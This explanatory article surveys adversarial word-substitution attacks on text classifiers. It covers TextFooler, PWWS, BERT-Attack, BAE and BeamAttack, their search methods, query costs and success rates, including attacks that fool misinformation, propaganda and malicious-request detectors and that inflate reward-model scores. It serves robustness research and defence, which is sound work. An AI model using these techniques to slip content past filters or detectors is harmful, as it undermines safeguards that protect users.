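# Deterministic and stochastic methods for generating adversarial text

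## What a text attack consists of and where chance enters

In work on language, an adversarial example is a text that someone has altered so that a model makes a mistake on it even though the correct answer has not changed. The classifier or language model under attack is called the target model. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a five-word example. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" makes the same classifier label the sentence negative with 100% confidence, although the reviewer's opinion of the actor is the same.

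The idea came to language from image recognition, where an attacker can change pixels by amounts too small to see. Text has no equivalent because two different sentences always differ visibly, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Researchers have therefore had to replace "looks identical" with something like "a person would read it the same way", which is much harder for a program to check.

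Many people who run such attacks want to know how far they can trust a model. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited the inputs of decision models, which return a choice or a score instead of prose. Developers use these models to route customer requests, filter content or pick a software tool. The researchers replayed 141 selected edits on 30 models, and all 24 models that had played no part in the selection made errors.

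Others use attacks to generate training data. In the TextAttack paper, Morris and colleagues trained a small classifier on film-review sentences. Its accuracy was 77.30% on clean text and 2.23% under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words one at a time with near-synonyms. Twenty rounds of training on TextFooler's output raised accuracy under attack to 29.63% but lowered accuracy on clean text by about 15 points.

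Text attacks also matter in security, where the opponent may be real. *WADBERT* (2026) describes a detector of malicious web requests that held up reasonably well against attacks that use only its outputs, and less well against one that uses its gradients, which show how each word affects the prediction. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers attackers who edit a passage until a search system ranks it first. It also covers attacks on reward models, which grade answers during the training of other models. In these, the attacker edits a poor answer until it scores above a better one.

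### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues break every attack into a goal, a set of allowed changes, a list of constraints and a search method. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) organise their survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, around the same four parts, because many attacks that look different differ in only one of them.

An attack's goal defines what counts as success. An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. Goals for translation systems can be more unusual. Roth and colleagues describe an attack meant to make "22C" appear in a German translation, which succeeded by changing "100F" to "102F" in the English.

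For word replacement, the allowed changes are a candidate set of substitutes for each word. Attackers fill these sets from a thesaurus, from a language model's predictions for a blanked-out word, or from word embeddings, which represent words as points in space so that words used in similar ways lie close together. Plain embeddings also put "fast" near "slow", so many attacks use counter-fitted embeddings, which are adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

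Constraints then throw out bad texts. Morris and colleagues sort them into four kinds and illustrate these with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Writing "winter's day" breaks the constraint on meaning, and "compares thee" breaks the one on grammar. Heavy misspelling breaks a limit on how many characters may differ. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar but tells the reader that somebody has been at the text. In their notation, for a target model $F$, an original text $x$, a goal test $G$ and constraints $C_1,\dots,C_n$, an altered text $x'$ counts as a success when

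$$G(F, x') \text{ is true and } C_i(x, x') \text{ is true for every } i.$$

The constraints in that formula are meant to keep the correct answer the same, but they don't guarantee it and sometimes work poorly. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning, but it changes the correct label if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's. Lan and colleagues measured the size of this problem on current systems. Their edits made Jev, the decision model they built the edits against, err on 69.7% of inputs. The figure fell to 36.6% when they counted an edit only if two other language models, which had not seen the reference answer, could still recover it from the altered text.

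The search method picks which altered texts to try on the target model, and in what order. Papers highlight this part of an attack, but its contribution to the attack's success is the hardest to judge fairly. An attack with loose constraints has more texts to choose from and will succeed more often with any search method. For this reason, the maintainers of TextAttack, a software library that now includes 24 published attacks, advise against comparing those attacks as supplied.

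### The size of the search space

The search space is the set of all altered texts that the candidate sets and constraints allow. Suppose that a text has $W$ words and each has $T$ substitutes. Every position then has $T+1$ options, since it can also keep its original word. Multiplying across positions and removing the unaltered text gives the count in Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*:

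$$(T+1)^W - 1.$$

A 20-word sentence with 5 substitutes per word yields about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ possible texts. With 10 substitutes per word, the number is about $6.7 \times 10^{20}$, and a program that tried a thousand texts a second would need some 21 billion years to try them all. Constraints on the whole sentence reduce the number, but finding out by how much requires checking the texts.

In practice, candidate sets vary in size from word to word, so *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the actual sizes together, counting the original word in each set. Longer documents give very large totals. For the film reviews in the IMDB collection, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) reports a median of $10^{31}$ possible variants and a maximum of $10^{271}$.

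Few of the possible texts are close to the original. In the 20-word sentence with 10 substitutes per word, 200 texts differ from the original in exactly one word, 19,000 in two and 1.14 million in three. An attacker who wants small changes can try all of these, given enough time. At some point beyond three changes there are too many texts to try, and the attacker has to use a search method to guess which ones will work.

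### What researchers measure

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack succeeds. Papers disagree about the denominator. Lan and colleagues divide by the inputs that the model answered correctly before the attack. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides by the whole test set $D$:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathbf{1}\left[F(x') \neq y \text{ and } F(x) = y\right],$$

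where $y$ is the correct label and the bracket counts 1 when both conditions hold. Take a model that is right 80% of the time, and an attack that fools it on half of those inputs. The division by correct inputs gives 50%, the formula 40%. A second choice concerns attacks that produce several altered versions of each input. If one version in ten works, Lan and colleagues' sample-level rate counts the input as a full success, while their candidate-level rate records one success in ten.

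A query is one call to the target model during an attack. Queries take time and often cost money, and Yoo and colleagues use the average number of queries as a proxy for running time. An attack's success rate also depends on how many queries the attacker may make. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* allowed up to 512 editing steps per text, because a lower limit could make the same models look more robust than they are.

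The edit count, or $L_0$ distance, is the number of words that differ from the original. Many papers convert it to a percentage of the text, which makes short texts look heavily edited. For example, changing "Perfect" to "Spotless" in a five-word sentence gives an edit count of one, but changes 20% of the text. A minimal edit is an adversarial example with the lowest edit count in the search space.

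A TextAttack tutorial reports these measures for a simple attack and shows that a success rate means little alone. The attack can only replace words with "banana", and it has no constraint on meaning. It fooled a topic classifier on eight of ten news articles, a success rate of 80%. The articles averaged 63 words, and the attack changed 18.71% of words and used 934 queries on average. In one article, it changed "E-mail scam" to "banana scam", and the classifier's label changed from science and technology to world news.

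Two more measures exist to catch the bananas. A sentence-similarity score comes from an encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into a list of numbers, or vector. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the original's vector $u$ and the altered text's vector $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Most of these attacks use the Universal Sentence Encoder. Morris and colleagues report that its scores reach a correlation of 0.782 on a standard benchmark of sentence similarity, compared with 0.865 for a version of BERT tuned for the purpose. The encoder is good enough to filter out gross changes, but a sentence can easily still score high after its meaning has changed.

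Perplexity stands in for fluency. A language model assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability given the tokens before it, and for a text of $N$ tokens

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right).$$

A language model assigns low probabilities to awkward wording, so awkward text has a high perplexity. Yoo and colleagues use GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to report how much an attack raises perplexity. Perplexity doesn't measure whether the attack preserved the meaning, so a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning also has a low perplexity.

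### Four places for a random draw

A deterministic attack always produces the same text from the same input and model outputs. A stochastic attack makes random draws, so two runs can produce different texts. These definitions cover the attacker's program, where chance can enter when the program proposes substitutes and when it searches among them. Chance can also enter from outside the program, through the target model's answer and the scoring of that answer.

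Chance is easiest to see in the step that proposes substitutes. *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition* (2023) describes about the simplest version, which looks up a word's synonyms in the WordNet dictionary and picks one at random. The more elaborate method in *R&R* (2021), short for rewrite and rollback, blanks out several words, draws replacements from a probability distribution that depends partly on a language model, and later undoes any edit that isn't necessary for the misclassification.

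A language model in the loop does not by itself make an attack stochastic, since the program can simply take the model's top-ranked guesses. The dial between the two is the temperature $\tau$, the setting that controls how random a language model's output is. If the model gives candidate word $j$ the raw score $p_j$, the program draws it with probability

$$q_j = \frac{e^{p_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{p_k/\tau}}.$$

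*A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers* (2021) uses this rule in a baseline attack, SamplingFool. The draw approaches a fixed choice of the highest-scoring word as $\tau$ goes to zero, and a uniform draw from the whole vocabulary as $\tau$ grows without limit.

A familiar search method that uses chance is the genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and randomly picks which word of each to change next. Yoo and colleagues class it and particle swarm search as non-deterministic, and greedy search and beam search as deterministic. Greedy search keeps the best altered text at each step, and beam search keeps the best few. The random element can be tiny, as in one variant they tested, an ordinary greedy attack that visits the words in random order.

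TextFooler makes no random draws, but its target can be a language model whose answers vary. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that, even at temperature zero, exact repeats of a prompt gave different outputs about a quarter of the time for gpt-4o-mini and less than a tenth of the time for llama3.1-8b. This is why Lan and colleagues also sent the unaltered inputs again, since some decisions may flip without an attack. The TextAttack library can hide this variation because it stores the target model's output for every text it has tried. Within one attack, a repeated text gets the stored answer, so the variation appears only when someone runs the attack again.

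Scoring involves no chance when the target model returns a label, because the program only compares two labels. Free-text answers need a judge, which is a model or rule that decides whether an answer counts as a success. If the judge is a language model, it can give different verdicts on the same answer. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) used GPT-4.1 at temperature zero to compare two fixed sets of answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison. The overall score moved by about one point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes switched between win, tie and loss.

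Judges can be more consistent than this. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had a judge classify 774 incomplete pieces of agent work eight times each, and the judge was unanimous on 91.1% of them. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable because the tasks differ, and neither study scored adversarial attacks. Yorke's further results suggest that verdicts are least stable in close cases. They flipped on 43.4% of the prompts where the judge had seen a tie, but on only about 5% of those with a wide margin. When the instructions asked for only the verdict, without reasoning, disagreement between reruns fell to 2.0–7.0%. An attack's success rate will therefore probably stay steady from run to run while the list of successful texts changes.

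### Fixed rules, fewest edits, repeatable results

An attack can have any one of these three properties without the others: it follows fixed rules, it makes the smallest possible change, and it gives the same result on a second run. The word "deterministic" tends to suggest all three.

Deterministic attacks vary widely in how many words they change. Yoo and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews with several search methods, using the same embedding-based substitutes, and compared results on the texts that every method attacked successfully. Deterministic beam search, keeping eight texts at each step, changed 3.20% of the words. A deterministic greedy attack that ranks words by the effect of deleting them changed 6.85%, slightly more than the random swarm search at 6.61%. Even 3.20% may not be the minimum, because beam search discards texts that might have led to smaller changes.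 Yang and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own method, which keeps only the most promising texts at each step to limit computation. They designed it to reduce edits, and it randomly samples texts when choosing which position to alter next.

An attack that always finds the fewest edits can still return different texts on different runs. For example, a program might try every one-word change, then every two-word change, and so on, stopping at the first success. It always returns a minimal edit, regardless of the order in which it tries changes of the same size. But if that order is random and two different one-word changes both fool the classifier, two runs can return different sentences, each with one word changed.

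A stochastic attack can be made repeatable by fixing its seed, the number that starts the random generator. A genetic algorithm running against an unchanging classifier on one machine will then make the same draws and produce the same text every time. Even a deterministic attack is repeatable only if the model returns the same outputs for the same inputs, which a hosted model may not do. Computers round the results of additions, so $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can differ in the last digit. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces changed outputs at temperature zero to this cause. When the two best-scoring tokens nearly tie, a last-digit difference can swap them.

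The same problem can occur in a greedy attack whenever two substitutes have nearly equal scores, and a different choice early on changes the text that every later step starts from. Fixing the seed doesn't prevent this because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the seed controls only the sampling. Variation in the arithmetic has to be removed separately, with server software that returns the same scores whichever batch a request is in.

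## Greedy word replacement: TextFooler and its relatives

A greedy attack changes one word at a time. At each step it keeps the change that most lowers the target model's score for the correct answer, and never undoes it. This cuts a search over billions of possible texts down to a few hundred queries. Most attacks in the TextAttack library search this way. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, which researchers often compare new attacks with.

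### How TextFooler works

TextFooler needs only the target model's predicted label and confidence scores. It begins by deleting each word of the text in turn and recording how far the score for the correct label falls. If $F_y(x)$ is the score for the correct label $y$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without its $i$-th word, the importance of that word is

$$I_i = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus i}).$$

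If deleting a word changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score to the word's importance score, which moves the word further up the ranking. It then drops stop words such as "the" and "none", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

Starting with the most important word, the program looks up the 50 nearest words in counter-fitted embeddings and keeps those with a cosine similarity above 0.7. A part-of-speech tagger removes candidates of a different word class. The program then tries each remaining candidate in the sentence and uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to discard any that push sentence similarity below a threshold. In the paper's prose, the encoder compares each new text with the original, but in its pseudocode, it compares each new text with the current, partly altered one. Under the pseudocode's rule, a series of small changes could each pass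 the check but together move the text far from the original.

Only the surviving candidates go to the target model. If any of them changes the label, the attack picks the one whose sentence is most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate with the lowest score for the correct label, provided that score is lower than before, and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if it runs out of words to replace.

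Here is an example in which all the scores and candidates are invented. A classifier gives the review "A dull script wastes a gifted cast" a score of 0.96 for "negative", which is correct. Deleting words one at a time gives these results, leaving out the two stop words:

| Deleted word | Score for "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| wastes | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| dull | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| cast | 0.94 | 0.02 |
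| script | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| gifted | 0.98 | −0.02 |

TextFooler starts with "wastes". The tagger rejects "garbage" because it is a noun, and the sentence encoder rejects "spends". The remaining candidates, "squanders" and "misuses", give scores of 0.81 and 0.74. Neither score is below 0.5, so the label stays the same and the attack keeps the lower-scoring "misuses". It then tries three replacements for "dull" in the altered sentence: "boring" (0.66), "drab" (0.31) and "lacklustre" (0.38). The last two change the label. "Lacklustre" has the higher sentence similarity, so the attack returns "A lacklustre script misuses a gifted cast". It has used 13 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions and five for the candidates.

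Suppose that "drab" would have scored 0.48 in the original sentence. A one-word edit would then have been enough, but TextFooler missed it because it had already substituted "misuses". If "script" and "cast" have two substitutes each and "gifted" has three, there are 431 possible altered texts. TextFooler tried five of them, and would have tried 12 if it had gone through every word.

### TextFooler's original results

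Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each of seven datasets. Five of the datasets are for classification, and two, SNLI and MultiNLI, are for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the results against BERT. The success column is the share of BERT's correct answers that the attack turned into errors, calculated from the two accuracy figures.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success | Words changed | Queries |
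|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 87% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG's News (topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 87% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake News | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 96% | 18.5% | 60 |
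| MultiNLI (matched) | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 89% | 15.2% | 78 |

Older kinds of neural network did worse. A convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB fell from 89.2% to zero after the attack changed 3.5% of the words, and a recurrent network's fell from 89.8% to 0.3% after it changed 5.1%.

These figures date from 2019 and apply to small models. The BERT tested had 110 million parameters. The results were striking at the time because BERT had seemed much more robust than its predecessors, yet an attack with no access to its internals made it fail on every task.

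The percentages make some edits look smaller than they are. Replacing 16.7% of the words in a short film review changes about three words, but replacing 11.7% in an article from the fake-news dataset changes about 104. On that dataset, the attack easily made the classifier label real articles fake but was much less successful at the reverse.

The sentence-similarity check makes the attack somewhat less successful. When Jin and colleagues removed it, BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, and the average similarity score fell from 0.65 to 0.58. In a phrase about "expressive" faces, TextFooler replaced the adjective with "affective" when the check was on and with "diction" when it was off.

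### PWWS and the value of a good order

TextFooler ranks a word by how much the model relies on it. That says little about whether any allowed substitute will do damage. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, tried to fix this with an attack known as PWWS. It takes synonyms from WordNet and finds the best one for every word before it replaces anything. It then ranks the words by

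$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}\;\Delta P_i^*,$$

where $S_i$ is the word's saliency, meaning the drop in the correct label's score when an "unknown word" marker takes its place, and $\Delta P_i^*$ is the drop that its best synonym achieves.

If the marker has the same effect as deletion in the invented example, "wastes" has a saliency of 0.34 and a best gain of 0.22, and "dull" has a saliency of 0.25 and a best gain of 0.48. Without the common denominator, their scores are $e^{0.34}\times 0.22 \approx 0.31$ and $e^{0.25}\times 0.48 \approx 0.62$. PWWS therefore starts with "dull", replaces it with "drab" and succeeds with one edit. It needs 20 queries before its first replacement because it has to test every substitute of every word.

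The example also shows that a word's score depends mostly on its best gain. The saliency weights of the two words differ by only 9%, while one gain is more than double the other. Saliencies usually lie between 0 and 1, so the weights of two words rarely differ by more than a factor of $e$, or about 2.7.

PWWS treats names separately. It replaces a place name, for instance, with the most common place name that never occurs in texts with the correct label. Ren and colleagues accept that this slightly changes the meaning. The change may be harmless for a sentiment classifier, but replacing a name in a factual claim could easily change the correct answer.

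Ren and colleagues also tested how much the order matters, by giving several attacks the same synonyms and the same rule for choosing among them. The table shows the accuracy of two IMDB review classifiers after each attack and the share of words changed.

| Order | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 10.00%, 15.06% of words | 3.57%, 4.34% of words |
| Saliency only | 9.64%, 14.38% of words | 3.93%, 4.68% of words |
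| PWWS | 5.50%, 3.81% of words | 2.00%, 3.38% of words |

Ranking words by saliency alone was barely better than going from left to right on one model and slightly worse on the other. This seems to contradict Jin and colleagues, who found the ranking crucial. When they replaced words in random order, BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on short film reviews and 80.8% on AG's News, compared with 11.5% and 12.5% under the normal attack.

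The two experiments had different limits on edits. Jin and colleagues held the share of changed words fixed, so an attack that used its edits on unimportant words had none left for the important ones. Ren and colleagues let each attack continue until the label changed. Yoo and colleagues also let attacks run through the whole text, and their results fall between those of the other two. Against BERT on Yelp reviews, choosing words in random order lowered the success rate from 33.7% to 29.9% with embedding-based substitutes, and from 91.9% to 72.3% with substitutes from HowNet, a hand-built database of word meanings. With the embedding-based substitutes, it also raised the share of words changed from 6.85% to 8.18%. A good order thus matters most when the attacker can make only a few edits.

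### Substitutes from a masked language model

Embeddings and dictionaries give a word the same substitutes wherever it appears. This leads to mistakes such as "One man testify the ransom money to the other", where TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify". *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) and *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) use BERT to find substitutes that fit the context. BERT, a model trained to predict blanked-out words, gives every word in its vocabulary a probability for any position in a text. Both attacks take the $K$ most probable words, so neither draws at random.

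BERT-Attack ranks words by how much the score drops when a mask token replaces each one, and it attacks only a set share of the top-ranked words. It then runs BERT once over the intact text to get candidates for every position. It leaves the words visible because a model that can see "cat" in "I like the cat" tends to suggest words closer to it, whereas "dog" would fit just as well if "cat" were masked. When BERT splits a rare word into several pieces, the attack combines the top candidates for each piece and uses perplexity to choose the most plausible whole words. The attack stops at the first candidate that changes the label.

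BAE ranks words by the effect of deleting them, as TextFooler does. It then masks each word in the partly edited text and uses BERT to predict replacements. The candidates therefore take earlier edits into account, but BERT has to run again for each word. BAE keeps the top 50 predictions and filters them by part of speech and by a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.8. If several candidates change the label, it picks the one whose sentence is most similar to the original. BAE can also insert new words beside existing ones, which none of the attacks described so far can do.

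A replacement word that fits the context can still reverse the meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that BERT may well suggest "bad" when "good" is masked in "the food was good". For sentiment tasks, BERT-Attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, though Li and colleagues concede that some still get through.

On Yelp reviews, BERT-Attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to 5.1%, changing 4.1% of words and using 273 queries on average. For TextFooler, Li and colleagues list 6.6% accuracy, 12.8% of words changed and 743 queries. The gap in edits was widest on fake-news articles, where BERT-Attack changed 1.1% of words, or about 10 per article, compared with 104 for TextFooler. In one film review, BERT-Attack changed "I highly recommend it" to "I inordinately recommend it", and the classifier's label changed from positive to negative.

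TextAttack lists TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE under the same search method, greedy search with a word ranking, so they differ largely in their candidates and constraints. BAE's results suggest that these have a large effect. When BAE could only replace words, it was weaker than TextFooler on all four sentiment datasets, leaving BERT with 31–46% accuracy compared with 27–32% for TextFooler. When BAE could both replace and insert words at each position, BERT's accuracy fell to 12–19%.

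Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that replacement worked poorly because the BERT that supplied the words and the BERT under attack started from the same parameters. The same was true of BERT-Attack, which still left its target with very little accuracy, so BAE's stricter filters may be the better explanation.

### Beam search and the cost in queries

Attacks that rank the words save queries by looking at one position at a time. A full greedy search has no ranking, so at every step it tries every substitute for every word and keeps the single best text. Beam search keeps the best $b$ texts instead and expands all of them at the next step. With $b=1$, it is a full greedy search.

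The first step of a beam search tests every one-word change, so with two possible labels it always finds a one-word adversarial example if the search space contains one. In the invented example, it would test the 12 one-word changes, find "drab" and stop after 13 queries, the same number TextFooler used to find a worse edit. Beam search has no such guarantee when the minimal edit is two or more words.

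The methods differ most in how their cost grows with the length of the text. For a text of $W$ words with $T$ substitutes each, an attack with a ranking makes at most $1 + W + WT$ queries: one for the original, one per word for the ranking, and one per substitute. PWWS tests all the substitutes in advance and then needs up to $W$ more queries as it makes its replacements. A full greedy search that may change each word once needs up to

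$$WT + (W-1)T + \dots + T = \frac{T\,W(W+1)}{2}$$

queries after the first. Beam search multiplies every step but the first by $b$. The table gives the rate of growth and the worst case for a 20-word sentence with 10 substitutes per word.

| Search | Grows with | Most queries |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE (replacement only) | $W \cdot T$ | 221 |
| PWWS | $W \cdot T$ | 241 |
| Full greedy search | $W^2 \cdot T$ | about 2,100 |
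| Beam search, $b=8$ | $b \cdot W^2 \cdot T$ | about 15,400 |

Attacks usually need far fewer queries than the worst case. With 50 candidates per word, TextFooler could need nearly 11,000 queries for a 215-word IMDB review. It averaged 1,134, because the filters remove most candidates and the label often changes early.

Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on Yelp reviews, which are long texts, giving each search method the same substitutes. The attacks averaged 189 queries with a deletion ranking, 810 with full greedy search and 5,546 with beam search ($b=8$). On the short sentences of SNLI, full greedy search needed only 7 queries and the deletion ranking 22. The ranking uses one query per word before the attack tries any substitutes, and in a short sentence that is more queries than the ranking saves.

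### BeamAttack on misinformation classifiers

Beam search can also follow a ranking of words by importance. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) extends an earlier attack that does this. BeamAttack visits words in order of importance, and it can replace each one with a substitute from RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, delete it, or leave it unchanged.

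Letting the search leave a word unchanged addresses the problem in the invented example. If the beam still holds the unaltered sentence when the search reaches "dull", the search can try "drab" there and find the one-word edit, even though "wastes" ranked first. BeamAttack then keeps searching until it has several successful texts, usually ten, and returns the one most similar to the original according to BLEURT, a trained similarity score.

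The researchers tested it on five tasks: recognising unreliable news by its style, detecting propaganda, checking facts, spotting rumours on Twitter and detecting false claims about COVID-19. For each task they attacked a recurrent network, a BERT classifier and a RoBERTa classifier trained partly on adversarial examples.

In 13 of the 15 combinations, the attack succeeded on at least 97% of texts. The two exceptions were in rumour detection, where the success rate was 80% on BERT and 87% on RoBERTa. The overall rate was 97.16%, slightly below the "over 99%" in the paper's abstract. BERT-Attack did much worse against the hardened RoBERTa models, with success rates between 32% and 79%.

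BeamAttack needed far more queries to achieve this. On propaganda detection with RoBERTa, it averaged 10,287 per text, compared with 118 for BERT-Attack. Many of those queries brought little improvement. In a test on 30 propaganda texts, the researchers widened the beam and the candidate lists together. A beam of 20 already succeeded every time with 1,334 queries, while a beam of 100 used 16,500 and raised the similarity score from 0.56 to 0.63.

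Fazla and colleagues' counts suggest that about 36% of successful attacks (about 2,350 of 6,503) needed only one substitution, although they write that the majority did. One was still the most common number of substitutions. Adversarial texts with one to three changes were most common for the recurrent network and least common for RoBERTa, and the order reversed for texts with four or more.

Many of these texts do not count as adversarial examples, because their meaning changed. For example, one attack turned "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" into "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". Human judges in a shared competition rated 7% of the BeamAttack texts they saw as keeping the original meaning, 63% as changing it, and 30% as nonsense. The sample came entirely from the fact-checking task, and 96% of it targeted RoBERTa, so the other tasks may have gone better. But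 changes of meaning are most harmful in fact-checking, because a different claim can have a different correct answer.

Such results are unsurprising because RoBERTa proposes words for a blank without access to the original word, and the search keeps whichever texts most affect the classifier. The method uses BLEURT only at the end, to choose among successful texts that may all be bad. The word "facts" appeared as a substitute in 559 cases and "advertisement" in 488, probably because the classifiers treated these words as strong evidence for one label.

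BeamAttack isn't deterministic in every configuration either. In three of the 15 combinations, it ranked words with LIME, which randomly alters the text many times and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses. In a comparison on fact-checking with BERT, LIME raised the average number of queries from 733 to 5,520, while the similarity score rose only from 0.82 to 0.84.

### What a fixed order leaves out

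A fixed order makes the attack deterministic, so a developer who retrains a model and repeats the attack can attribute any difference in the results to the model. The low query count makes it practical to attack thousands of texts, for example to produce training data.

The path a greedy search takes depends heavily on the model that supplies its scores, so a text that fools one model may reveal little about another. When Jin and colleagues altered IMDB reviews to fool a convolutional network, BERT still classified 90.2% of them correctly. BERT did worse on SNLI texts altered to fool another older model, classifying 67.7% correctly.

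The ranking can also be wrong from the start because it scores each word alone, which underrates words that repeat the same signal. In a review that calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", deleting either word may barely move the score because the other remains. Both words then rank low, even though replacing both might change the label. TextFooler also doesn't update the ranking as it replaces words.

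Even with a good ranking, the attack tries few combinations. Once TextFooler has chosen "misuses", it never tests "squanders" together with "drab". PWWS is even less flexible because it chooses every substitute by its effect on the original text, so it cannot adjust when two replacements cancel out. In a 20-word sentence with 10 substitutes per word, TextFooler tries at most 200 of the $6.7\times10^{20}$ altered texts. If it fails, the model may still be wrong on some of the others.

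## Finding the fewest word changes with proof

Most rule-based attacks do not guarantee a minimal edit. They stop at the first text that fools the model, and that text may contain more changes than it needs. Three words are enough to show this. Suppose that a classifier with two labels gives a text a score of 0.90 for the correct label, and that the label changes when the score falls below 0.5. The attacker may swap words A, B and C, each for one substitute, with these invented results:

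| Words swapped | Score for the correct label |
|---|---|
| A | 0.70 |
| B | 0.80 |
| C | 0.81 |
| A and B | 0.62 |
| A and C | 0.60 |
| B and C | 0.45 |
| A, B and C | 0.40 |

Greedy search swaps A first because that lowers the score most. It then adds C, since the score is 0.60 with A and C but 0.62 with A and B. The label still hasn't changed, so it swaps B as well and succeeds with three swaps. The minimum is two swaps, B and C. Each looks unpromising alone, but together they lower the score by 0.45, more than double the sum of their separate effects. Greedy search tried six of the seven altered texts but missed the one with only B and C swapped.

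A beam search of width two keeps both A and B after the first step. It then tries C together with B and finds the two-word edit. But a beam can fail in the same way. If a fourth word, D, gives 0.82 alone, and C and D are now the only pair that changes the label, the beam drops both words after the first step and never tests them together. A wider beam would find this pair but could miss another whose words rank lower.

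### Trying every change in order of size

The program described earlier tests every one-word change, then every two-word change, and so on until one succeeds. This guarantees a minimal edit, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same text. For example, the program tries three-word changes only after every smaller change has failed, so if a three-word change succeeds, three is the minimum.

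If no allowed change of up to $r$ words alters the model's correct answer on a text, the model's robustness radius on that text is at least $r$. The radius is the largest $r$ for which this holds. In the example above, it is one.

The difficulty is the number of texts. With $W$ words and $T$ substitutes for each, the number that differ from the original in exactly $r$ words is

$$\binom{W}{r}\,T^r.$$

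The table gives the numbers for a 20-word sentence with 5 substitutes per word, and the time a program would need at a thousand texts a second.

| Words changed | Texts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 | 4,750 | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 142,500 | 2.4 minutes |
| 4 | 3,028,125 | 50 minutes |
| 5 | 48,450,000 | 13.5 hours |

For a 215-word film review with 5 substitutes per word, the three-word changes alone number about 204 million and would take 57 hours.

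### Four problems and their difficulty

Yang and colleagues distinguish four questions about a text and its search space. The complexity classes below apply to neural networks in general, and the questions may be easier to answer for a particular model.

| Problem | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Is there an adversarial example? | in NP |
| Optimisation | Which adversarial example has the fewest edits? | NP-hard |
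| Proving | Is the search space free of adversarial examples? | in coNP |
| Counting | How many adversarial examples are there? | #P-hard |

A problem is in NP if a program can check a "yes" answer quickly, which here only requires running the proposed text through the model. A problem is in coNP if a program can check a "no" answer quickly. One adversarial example refutes the claim that none exists, but there may be no short proof that the claim is true. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and no known method solves one in polynomial time, meaning time that grows as a fixed power of the input's length. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

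Ordinary attacks such as TextFooler address only the first problem, and only when they succeed. A failed attack leaves all four open.

The proving problem becomes much easier once someone fixes the radius. If a text has $n$ words and the largest candidate set has $v$ members, counting the original word, then the set $\Omega_r(X)$ of texts within $r$ changes of the original $X$ satisfies

$$|\Omega_r(X)| \le \binom{n}{r}\,v^r.$$

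For a fixed $r$, the right-hand side grows no faster than $(nv)^r$, so a program can test every text in polynomial time. This is Yang and colleagues' entire proof. But because $r$ is the exponent, doubling the length of a text multiplies the work by about 8 at a radius of three and about 1,000 at a radius of ten. The theorem also doesn't cover a radius that grows with the text, such as a quarter of its words.

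### What exhaustive checking found

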